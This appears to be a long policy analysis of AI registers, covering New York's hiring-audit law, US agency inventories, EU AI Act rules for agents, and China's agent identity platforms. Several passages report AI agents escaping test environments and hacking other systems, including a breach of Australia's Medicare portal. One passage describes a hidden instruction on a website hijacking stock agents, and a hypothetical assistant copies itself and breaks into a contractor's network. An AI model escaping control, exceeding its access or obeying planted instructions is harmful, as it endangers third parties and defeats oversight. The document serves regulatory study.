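New York City has a stricter rule for private employers, Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law requires disclosure but doesn't create a register, because the city keeps no central list of the audits. The law still provides the best evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them.

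The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a bank in Manhattan uses Shortlist and gives its score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for an interview and a written test, the law applies. An insurer next door that uses the same tool but gives the interview 40% and the score 30% does not have to publish an audit. A candidate who applied to both would not know why only the bank had posted one.

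About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit without publishing it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so researchers can count only the employers that comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

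*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search that found more audits but had the same difficulty. The search took hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit. The paper compares this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, and much of that software includes AI. Some of these companies may have no jobs in New York, and some may use the software in ways the law doesn't cover. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, if the law covered all 490 or so companies using the software, to 100%, if it covered only the ten with audits. The true rate is probably much nearer the low end, but nobody can prove it from public documents.

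### What the published audits leave out

The audits that employers did publish look reassuring. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

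One explanation is that most of the tools are fair. Another is that employers with poor results kept them private, which would make the published audits a biased sample. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the pattern, but they can't tell from their data how much.

Missing information about candidates could also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, but another 20 women left the question about sex blank and none of them were selected. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate from 42% to 35%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's from 0.84 to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data like this.

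Published audits are also easy to lose. Employers and auditors often replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data. A central register that kept old versions would have prevented these losses and spared them most of the searching.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcing the law, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that state auditors made to the city's helpline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of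 breaking the law. Because so many calls failed to reach the agency, the city could not infer from a lack of complaints that employers were obeying the law.

The city agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

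The choice of companies is more troubling than the number of missed problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists of employers that researchers already knew had published an audit, so an employer that published nothing could not have been included. The city told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had mostly looked at companies that had at least tried to comply.

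Sources disagree about whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the auditors' view that it may do so but rarely does. The agency blamed a lack of resources. It fully accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and promised to handle complaints better, but it declined to study why it received so few or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

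### Why entries are missing or wrong

The American inventories, the hiring law and China's generative AI filing differ in who decides what is covered and in what happens afterwards:

| | US federal inventories | New York City's hiring law | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the duty applies | The agency | The employer | The company |
| What can happen to those who stay out | A critical audit | A fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day | Removal from app stores or a takedown |
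| Who checks the content | Auditors, from time to time | The city, for 32 companies in two years | Officials, before approval |
| What the registrant gains | Little | Little, and some legal risk | Access to users, and often a subsidy |

Self-classification causes the most problems where the rule depends on how people use a tool, because outsiders can't observe that. Federal agencies must treat a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. The Biden administration's wider test covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids the stricter label by pointing out that a person reviews the AI's output, although that output may shape the person's decision.

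The same argument can remove whole categories of software. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A federal agency whose recruiters used Shortlist might therefore put it in the lighter category, while EU law treats it as high-risk.

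Friedler suggests asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to establish. But officials who answer honestly would have to include many minor tools, such as one that transcribes interviews. That seems acceptable if each tool needs only a short register entry. It would be harder to justify if each tool also needed an impact assessment.

Vague definitions cause mistakes even among people who want to comply. Brookings reports that some federal offices don't know what to report or in how much detail. NASA's sudden jump suggests that a clearer instruction can change a list more than any new technology. A regulator could reduce this problem with worked examples, but they would not help with managers who understand the definition and dispute it. At the Small Business Administration, managers insisted that the fraud project was not high-impact, even though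 the model could flag a loan as fraudulent.

A penalty has little effect if nobody is likely to impose it. Wright and colleagues calculate that a single violation of the hiring law could cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer that puts its chance of being caught at 1% would expect to lose about $5,500. Posting an audit with a bad ratio might lead to a discrimination case that costs far more, so a cautious lawyer could consider it safer not to publish. The city unintentionally strengthened this incentive by reviewing only employers that had published audits.

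Requiring people to register their decision that a rule doesn't apply could avoid much of this. EU law requires this for exempt systems, and the American inventory for 2025 lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, so analysts could question those decisions. New York employers that decide the law doesn't cover them don't have to publish anything. If they had been required to post one sentence, such as "We use Shortlist, but it is not our main criterion", Wright's students could have counted them separately from employers that ignored the law.

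### When something depends on an entry

People who design registers often assume that registration works best when the registrant needs it for something else, such as selling a product, winning a public contract or getting onto a platform. China's filing system for generative AI services fits this assumption well, since app stores check whether a service has filed. But nobody can show that coverage is higher in China than elsewhere without knowing how many systems should be registered. Local subsidies for filing also complicate the comparison.

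In April 2026, US federal agencies faced a deadline to bring certain high-impact AI uses into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added missing details, while in other cases agencies removed the high-impact label.

The timing suggests that the deadline caused some of these changes, although an agency could also have had good reasons to reclassify a use. Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 matched uses that agencies had placed in the riskier categories under Biden, 175 were labeled high-impact a year later and 32 were not. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The definition of high-impact made it easy to drop the label on that ground. Eight other uses moved up to high-impact.

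The two cases differ in what the consequence depends on. If a Chinese app store requires a registration number for every chatbot, a developer gains nothing by describing its chatbot as low-risk. In Washington, the safeguards applied only to uses with a particular label, and the agency that had to provide the safeguards also chose the label. A deadline gives that agency a reason to either fix its entry or reclassify it.

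New York's hiring law could have used a similar check. Job sites could have asked each employer for a link to its audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool. An employer that wanted to avoid the law would then have had to lie in writing, which is riskier than staying silent. Job sites would have had little reason to do this voluntarily, since turning away employers costs them money.

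Public procurement has not had a comparable test. The EU rule barring town councils from using unregistered high-risk tools does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The US bill on agents, which would rely partly on websites to check a registry, is only a draft.

Britain's experience suggests that registration can also work without a commercial reward. The number of records from departments rose from six to 125 after ministers made the template compulsory and promised results by a certain date. That method suits a government dealing with its own departments, because it knows them all and can ask each one what happened to its records. It would be much less effective with thousands of private companies, some of them unknown to the government.

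Checks by app stores and buyers improve a register's coverage more than its accuracy, because a store can quickly confirm an app's filing number but can't easily tell whether the app's underlying model has changed.

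## Why agents assembled from models and tools do not fit one entry

An app store that checks a filing number assumes that the number belongs to one product, made by one company for a known use. A town council that looks up Shortlist assumes the same. An AI agent can violate all three assumptions, because its parts may come together only after a user types a request.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the problem to the design of the EU's AI Act. It argues that the drafters tacitly assumed that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that everyone in the supply chain has a distinct role. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council still use the language of manufactured goods, referring to "individual units" of the same "type and model" to define which older systems get a grace period.

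Suppose a company in Lyon sells Deskhand, an agent for general office work. Inês, who runs the office of a building firm in Porto, asks it to prepare Thursday's site meeting. Deskhand's orchestrator, the software that plans the work, splits her request into steps. It sends the easy steps to a small, cheap model and the hard ones to a model from another developer, Halyard. It also connects a calendar and a document reader, and passes one step to another company's agent, which books a crane. The company in Lyon built the orchestrator, but it did not choose this combination of models, tools and agents and may never learn of it.

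Inês gave the agent its purpose. An hour later, she could ask the same agent to compare insurance quotes or write to a tenant about unpaid rent.

Agents are still subject to EU law. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent", but that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. When an agent is built on someone else's model, regulators have to supervise both the model and the system, and a different company is often responsible for each. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the line between agents and other AI blurry and still evolving. The rules apply to Deskhand wherever that line falls, but it is difficult to describe Deskhand on a form.

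### Counting the configurations

Suppose Deskhand can use any one of three models for a task and connect up to five tools from a catalogue of 40. If the order of the tools doesn't matter, the number of possible selections is:

| Tools connected | Possible selections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 780 |
| 3 | 9,880 |
| 4 | 91,390 |
| 5 | 658,008 |
| Total | 760,099 |

With three models to choose from, the total is 3 × 760,099 = 2,280,297 configurations. If Deskhand could connect each tool with either full or read-only access, there would be 67,802,211. Both figures are underestimates because they don't count different instructions or tasks that use several models.

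Instead of filing two million entries, the company in Lyon could list its three models and 40 tools on 43 lines, which anyone could read in a few minutes. But readers would learn little from the list about how the parts behave together. The company could not test every combination either, because the 2,280,297 configurations would take more than four years at one minute each.

Most configurations are harmless, and many make no practical difference. The ones that matter often involve a particular pair of tools. For example, an agent can pay a fake invoice that arrives by email only if it can both read email and make payments. Both tools appear in 27,534 of Deskhand's configurations, about 1.2% of the total. The 43-line list would show that Deskhand has both tools in its catalogue, but not whether it ever connects them at the same time.

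The company could rule out all 27,534 with one line of code that stops Deskhand from having access to both tools during the same task. A register could list rules like this. A customer would learn more from "never reads email and makes payments in the same task" than from the full catalogue, and an inspector could test the rule. The company would still have to identify the dangerous pairs in advance, and 40 tools make 780 pairs.

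### An office agent that ranks job applicants

The building firm has 80 applications for a site engineer job. Inês asks Deskhand to put them into a spreadsheet, then to add a column for years of experience. Finally, she asks which ten people the firm should meet.

The last question turns an office agent into a recruitment tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, which can be exempt. Scoring or ranking candidates is high-risk, and the result need only influence the decision appreciably. Inês may read all ten suggested applications herself and reject three, but Deskhand has still determined which 70 applications she probably won't read.

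The spreadsheet is harder to classify. Under the draft, preparatory functions can stay exempt only if they are separable from the high-risk system and don't feed results that materially influence a decision. Deskhand was doing clerical work when it made the spreadsheet at nine o'clock, but by ten past nine it had used the spreadsheet to choose ten candidates, so the earlier step may have lost its exemption.

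Deskhand probably has no entry in the EU database, because the company in Lyon regards it as ordinary office software. The table shows what the company could truthfully have written on the form for high-risk systems before the first sale, and how Inês's last question affects each answer.

| Field | Answer before the sale | After the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company in Lyon | Possibly wrong, because the building firm may now be the provider |
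| Trade name and traceable reference | "Deskhand" | Correct, but doesn't identify the model or tools used |
| Intended purpose, with components and functions | "Helps staff with documents, email and scheduling" | Fails: no mention of recruitment |
| Information used and operating logic | "A language model plans tasks and uses the files a customer connects" | True, but no use to a rejected applicant |
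| Status | On the market | Correct |
| Member states | All 27 | Correct |
| Declaration of conformity | None | Fails: the law requires one for a recruitment tool |
| Instructions for use | A general manual | Fails: nothing on the accuracy of rankings or how to supervise them |

When a registry entry describes an agent assembled from models and tools, only the answers that would suit any software product still hold. The answers about purpose, logic and instructions, which a rejected applicant would consult, either don't hold or contain almost no information.

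The company could try to fix the purpose field by listing everything Deskhand might do. An entry such as "Office work, including recruitment, credit checks, exam marking and benefit claims" would reasonably describe what a capable agent can do. But if every general agent had an entry like that, a search for recruitment tools would return all of them, and Shortlist would be hard to find among products that have never processed a CV.

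AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* describes a similar case, in which somebody connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. It advises reviewing an agent's classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. That is sensible for a team that plans such changes, but Inês changed the purpose with one sentence, and nobody in Lyon or Porto had a reason to review the classification.

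### Who becomes the provider

The provider of a high-risk system must register it, so somebody has to decide who the provider is. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer or other third party takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Inês did the last of these, if Deskhand was not already high-risk.

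Whether the product was high-risk depends on how the company in Lyon described it. The European Commission's draft counts a product sold for almost any use as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may be difficult, because many providers of general-purpose AI openly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing.

The possible outcomes for Deskhand are very different:

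| What the company in Lyon told customers | Provider of the recruitment tool | What the EU database should contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Handles any office task" | The company in Lyon | An entry for Deskhand, made before the first sale |
| "Handles any office task", with recruitment excluded only in the terms of service | Probably the company in Lyon | The same |
| "Not for recruitment", in the manual, contract, website and advertising | The building firm | An entry by the building firm, made before it used Deskhand to rank anyone |

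Under the first two outcomes, the duty at least falls to a company that understands the product. But most general agents would also become high-risk and need all the testing and documentation that classification requires. As with Shortlist, the database would not show which private firms use the product to hire.

Under the last outcome, a building firm becomes the legal maker of a recruitment system because someone typed a question. It would need a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it can't see. The July 2026 amendment obliges an original provider to help in such cases by sharing technical documentation and known limitations and giving access for testing, and it lets authorities fine a provider that refuses. But the company in Lyon doesn't have to help the building firm, because it clearly ruled out such uses. The supplier of the supermarket's chatbot could avoid the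 duty in the same way.

If Deskhand had 10,000 business customers and 2% of them used it to choose staff, the database should contain 200 entries for the same product, each from a different firm. It would more likely contain none, because few office managers know about Article 25.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on safety tests for agents, considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications and concludes that the duties fall on the agent's provider. It relies on the statement in the Commission's draft that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. But that statement concerns whether a company can escape the high-risk rules by having a person check the results. It doesn't address what happens when a customer gives the system a new purpose, which Article 25 expressly allows for. The paper's conclusion is right for an agent that its maker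 sells for every kind of work, but probably wrong for one whose maker has consistently excluded recruitment.

According to Nannini and colleagues, makers of general agents can either exclude sensitive uses by contract and by technical means, or build to meet the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. A technical block would make the exclusion more convincing, but blocking every task that involves a CV would also prevent Deskhand from printing one.

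Some cases don't fit Article 25. Suppose Inês had written only "please deal with the applications inbox", and Deskhand had ranked the candidates as a way of doing that. She would not have asked for a ranking, and the company in Lyon had excluded recruitment. Article 25 covers a person who modifies a system's purpose, and it is hard to say that either of them did. A court might hold the building firm responsible anyway, because the firm gave Deskhand access to the inbox.

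The Commission's draft classification guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The Article 25 guidelines will matter more for agents because they could determine whether a single request is enough to change a system's purpose or whether regular use is required.

### Agents that call other agents

Suppose Deskhand passes the ten names to Vetta, an agent that another company sells for checking business partners. Vetta searches social media and returns a risk score for each person. The two agents have then operated a recruitment system together, although neither company planned to build one with the other.

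Under the European Commission's draft, splitting a system into parts does not avoid the high-risk rules, and the same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions. Without this provision, a company could avoid the rules by selling a CV reader and a sorting tool, each harmless on its own, and letting customers combine them. The Commission would assess the two as a single system.

The draft covers linked components only where together they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, so *Boiling the Frog* goes too far in reading the same passage as potentially making all general-purpose models high-risk. For Deskhand and Vetta, it is unclear whose intention counts, because the orchestrator linked them during the task. Even if the two are legally one system, the draft doesn't specify who should register it.

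Product law normally relies on contracts when a product has parts from several suppliers. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. Deskhand called Vetta two seconds after finding it in a directory, so no lawyer reviewed an agreement first. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model.

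The choice of model could affect which authority supervises an agent. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others. If Halyard sold an office agent that used its own model for some steps and a rival's for the rest, it isn't obvious whether the AI Office or a national authority should handle a complaint.

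Gardhouse and colleagues describe how, in practice, three parties each know part of what a registry entry needs. The developer of a model knows most about it but can't foresee every set of tools that others will attach. The company that builds the agent knows the tools but depends on the developer for information about the model. The customer knows what the agent is for. If only one of them fills in the form, the parts that the other two know about will be guesses.

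The amended Act names agents in one place, a list of codes that outside bodies must use to state which kinds of AI systems they are qualified to assess. The list puts "Agentic AI" under code AIH 0401, which is for emerging technologies that no other code covers. A body that assesses a biometric agent may therefore need experts on agents. The change does not affect Deskhand, because providers of recruitment tools assess themselves, and it adds no field to the registration form. The term is also undefined, and most agents could fit the code for generative AI as well.

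Legal scholars have proposed two better starting points than the list of parts. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, where models, tools and other agents meet. Deskhand's orchestrator is the only component involved in every task, and the company in Lyon controls it. Nannini and colleagues would instead start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

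An inventory of that kind would have helped in Porto because it could include "reads messages from job applicants", a sign of possible high-risk use even if the company never mentions recruitment. But the company could list only the connections it knows about, and Deskhand's customers can add their own.

### Agents that never leave the developer

A developer can also run agents that it never sells. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

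An agent that its developer uses only internally would be missing from every register described so far. New York's list would show only that the developer exists. McKernon and colleagues' proposed register might omit even the agent's model, because developers would file before releasing a model and this one might never be released.

The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, according to a summary by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers didn't want laboratories to file paperwork for every experiment. A large developer may run thousands of agents a day in tests, most of which fail within minutes and harm nobody.

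The research exemption has become controversial because some agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

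There are decent arguments for and against applying the exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act to an agent that escapes its developer's control. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside somebody else's computer is certainly operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the developer would reply that it had planned no such trial. The exemption also ends when a system goes into service, which includes a company's own use of it in the EU. An agent that writes code for its developer every day is being used rather than tested, although a developer in California could answer that this use is not in the EU.

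The outcome matters for the investigations but much less for registration. Even if the Commission wins, an internal coding or security agent has no purpose listed in Annex III, so its developer would not have to enter it in the database.

A register could cover internal agents without an entry for each experiment if every large developer kept one standing entry listing a 24-hour contact and the network addresses from which its test agents connect. The operator of a health portal who saw strange traffic could then find out within minutes whom to call. The entry would help less with an agent that escaped through a hijacked computer, because its traffic would come from a different address.

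The Australian government would also have learned nothing from such an entry unless its staff had noticed the intrusion themselves. If OpenAI knew about the intrusion before September, a duty to report incidents within days would have helped more than any register.

### Five units compared

If an agent doesn't fit one entry, a registry still has to decide what each entry should cover. Suppose each of Deskhand's 10,000 customers sets up three roles, such as accounts, sales and general office work, with different permissions, and starts 50 tasks a day. The periods in the table are rough guesses.

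| Unit | Entries for Deskhand | How long an entry stays accurate | What it reveals about the ranking in Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | Years | A company in Lyon to complain to |
| Model | 3 | Months | Which models could have done it |
| Agent product | 1 | Weeks or months | Deskhand's catalogue of models and tools |
| Permission set | 30,000 | Until the customer changes it | The building firm let Deskhand read applications |
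| Instance | 500,000 a day | Minutes, then useful only as a record | The request, the model, the tools and the ten names |

Instance entries give the most information about a particular act, but they are also the most numerous and the shortest-lived. Deskhand alone would create about 400 times as many of them in a day as there were filed services on China's national list in October 2026. No official could review that many, and almost all would concern meetings, invoices and lost attachments.

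Registering each permission set would identify the customer, which an entry for the provider or product can't do, and a registry could hold 30,000 of them without much trouble. But permissions are a poor guide to purpose. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, recruitment agents and personal assistants both use email and a calendar, so both entries could read "may read email, may write to calendar". Yet recruitment agents are high-risk and personal assistants usually aren't, because the risk depends on the field an agent works in and whose rights it affects.

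Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity that people often confuse. "Thin" identity ties an act to the human or company behind it. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as something that has its own goals and persists over time. They think the law will need both, because owners can't fully control what capable agents do and the law must therefore also give the agents reasons to behave.

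Thick identity is much harder to record. Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles: agents work in swarms, models from rival companies cooperate, an agent's parts can all change one by one, many agents exist only for a moment, anyone can copy them, and outsiders can't see an agent's goals. If Deskhand starts 17 copies of itself to read the 80 applications, a registry could defensibly count either one agent or 18.

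A rejected applicant, a cheated hotel, and a regulator who wants to know whom to fine all need only thin identity, which links an agent to the companies behind it. An agent registry does not need to count the 18 copies as long as each one can be traced to the firm that built it and to the company in Lyon.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. Its owners would be on public record, and every act in its name would carry a digital certificate. A registry would list A-corps, which stay the same however often the agents inside them split or vanish. This works well for contracts, because a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but badly for break-ins, because an agent can hack a portal without showing one.

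### Linked entries

The best reply to the composition problem is that a registry could keep a separate entry for each provider, product, model and tool, and link them with identifiers. China's two-layer record already does a little of this by linking an app to its model. Customers could keep their permission sets and the company in Lyon could keep the instance logs, so the registry would need to hold neither.

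With linked entries, a registry doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of parts. Deskhand would need 45 entries: one for its provider, one for the product, three for its models and 40 for its tools. The makers of the models and most of the tools would register them once for all the agents that use them.

Linked entries would also help in Porto. If Deskhand's email to a rejected candidate carried an identifier, an investigator could follow it to the log, the building firm's permissions, the model and Vetta. The investigator could research such a case in an afternoon, whereas an unlinked register would provide little more than the company's name.

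However, the chain of records has to be complete. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. One group of the agents no longer exists, and the decisive approval came from an agent whose build number nobody recognises. If five companies take part in a task and each keeps its part of the record 95% of the time, the full chain survives in only about 77% of cases. The failures won't be random either, since whoever did something wrong has the most reason to get rid of the record.

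Agents may also call services that never registered. A registry could require registered agents to deal only with each other, but then Deskhand could hardly use the open web. A more practical rule would require Deskhand to record the address and time of every call to an unregistered service, so that its activity could at least be traced that far.

Identifiers also create risks. Chan warns that systems linking agents to identities could let attackers impersonate people, and that rival schemes might not work together, much as a business can't move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp. If Deskhand and Vetta used different schemes, the investigator couldn't trace activity from one to the other. Someone could also copy an agent along with its identifier. A digital signature makes this harder if the secret key is stored where the copy can't access it.

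Even a perfect chain would not settle who is responsible. The investigator would know that Inês asked the question, Deskhand planned the work, Halyard's model ranked the candidates and Vetta scored them, but each company could still point to another's entry. A registry could avoid some of this by requiring one company to accept complaints about the whole task, whoever was at fault. The company that runs the orchestrator would be the natural choice.

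Linked entries would also not reveal how the parts behave together. The entries for the email reader and the payment tool could both be accurate and reassuring, yet an agent that held both could still pay a fake invoice. Chan gives a larger example in which several businesses use the same company's agent to manage stock, and one hidden instruction on a supplier's website hijacks the agent at all of them. Linked entries would help officials find the affected businesses afterwards, but beforehand they would show only that the product was popular.

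Purpose is the hardest thing to capture because it exists only in the request. The company in Lyon could run software over Deskhand's logs to find high-risk uses and report only those, which would protect its customers' privacy. Suppose 500 requests a day, or one in a thousand, involve judging people for a job, a loan or a school place. If the software caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, it would produce 475 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than one alert in ten would be correct, and the building firm would have met its ten candidates before anyone had checked the alerts.

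## What the first government agent registries take from older regimes

Officials have begun to plan and build agent registries without a reliable way to record an agent's purpose. China, Singapore and Estonia have announced plans, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has introduced a bill for an American registry. Chinese officials want agents from different companies to be able to find and trust one another. Warner wants large websites to admit agents that work for the sites' customers. Singapore's government needs to keep track of the agents its own staff use, and Estonia's wants to let people limit what an agent does in their name.

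The American column in the table follows the June 2026 discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

| | China | United States (bill) | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Agent, with information about its developer | Company or person that provides an agent | Agent, with its owner | Agent |
| Trigger | None yet | Wanting to use a large platform's interface for agents | Use by a public officer | Not announced |
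| Fields | Identity, capabilities, developer, deployment, interface protocols, certifications | Left to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Owner and activities | Identification code; permissions the user sets |
| Checks | Identity; also testing in sensitive sectors | Self-attestation, then evaluation within 180 days | Automated checks of prompts and outputs | Not announced |
| Visibility | Searchable, but not clear by whom | Not specified | Apparently internal | Not announced |
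| Removal | Recalls in sensitive sectors | FTC strikes off the provider; platforms may refuse an agent | Not announced | Not announced |
| Progress by December 2026 | Policy paper in May; trial platforms by autumn | Introduced in July, sent to committee | In testing, with wider rollout planned for 2026 | Plan |

### China's policy paper

Three Chinese agencies, including the CAC, issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's official English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines", which is a fair description. The document does not require any company to register an agent. In Geopolitechs' translation, the agencies propose to "explore" registration platforms, the same verb they use for blockchain records of agents' behaviour, a system for evaluating agents' security, and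 early warnings about faulty components.

Some commentators say the paper became enforceable on 15 July 2026. There is no such date in Xinhua's Chinese announcement, in which the agencies still promise supporting policies. The date most likely comes from China's separate rules for AI companions, which do bind companies.

Several of the proposed fields resemble those in older registers. China's algorithm register already names the developer, and the EU form has a place for certificates. The capability declaration and the interface protocols are newer. The older registers were meant for people to read, but another company's agent could use these newer fields to work out whether an AI travel agent can book hotels and how to connect to it.

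The agencies discuss permissions in a different part of the paper, where they want to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. They don't include these limits in the information listed for the registration platforms. A hotel could therefore learn from the platforms that Marta's agent is able to pay, but not that she allowed it only €600.

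The wording is firmer for "sensitive sectors and key industries", where the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit and to apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. Filing comes from China's existing regimes and recalls from product safety law. Sorting AI by its field of use resembles the EU's list of high-risk areas more than China's own categories, which depend on the type of algorithm and its influence on public opinion.

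The new plan could close a gap in generative AI filing. A hospital that builds a diagnostic agent for its own doctors needs no filing today because the public can't use the agent, but it might need one under the plan. Officials haven't yet named the sectors, but healthcare, transport, media and public security are likely candidates because officials also support mandatory standards for agents in those fields.

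The plan also repeats the EU's difficulty with classifying agents by purpose. The agencies put office work in a lower-risk tier, where companies assess themselves, and platforms and industry bodies do most of the policing. If Deskhand, the office agent from Lyon, were on sale in China, it would start in that tier. The paper doesn't explain how it would move to another tier when a customer asked it to rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

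The agencies also want industry bodies to run voluntary credit ratings that would mark companies down for false advertising or hiding defects. The ratings might discourage false capability declarations if customers paid attention to them, but a company with something to hide could stay out of the scheme.

### The Chinese platforms that followed

Chinese institutions moved quickly from exploring agent registries to building them. In July 2026, officials presented seven guidance standards for connecting agents (GB/Z 185-2026), covering identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery and tool use. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 agents in important industries had received codes. That is more than the 1,245 generative AI services that had completed a filing by the end of October. The comparison suggests that an identity code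 requires much less review than a filing, though some of those agents may run on models that officials have examined.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs an identity network for agents. Its first centre was in Beijing, and a second began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September. According to CAICT's Li Bingqi, quoted in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (许晓婷 and 王玉婷, 2026), the network is meant to establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Li also described the network as a way for China to gain influence over the rules of the future internet.

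In October CAICT invited companies, universities and individual developers to apply for access to its agent identity network, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (李在山, 2026). The network registers identifiers, verifies identities and finds agents by what they can do. It also "resolves" identifiers, meaning that software can submit an agent's identifier and get back the agent's address.

CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain names, launched a different platform with Alibaba Cloud around the same time. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes how it works. The platform ties an agent's identity to a domain name, like a website's. Before dealing with another agent, an agent looks up that agent's domain name. The two then check each other's digital certificates and open an encrypted connection. The platform also records registrations in a log that nobody can alter.

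The log improves on the American inventories and New York's bias audits, whose older versions were easy to lose, because a permanent log would preserve earlier records. It would be more useful to an investigator if it also showed when an agent's model or tools changed, but the launch announcement mentions only registrations.

These platforms also come closest to what the hotel owner in Lisbon needs. The owner's booking software could use them to check an agent's identity in under a second, which it can't do with either of China's older lists. But a valid certificate proves only who controls a domain name, and fraudulent websites have them too. The hotel would know which company sent the five bookings, but not whether Marta authorised them.

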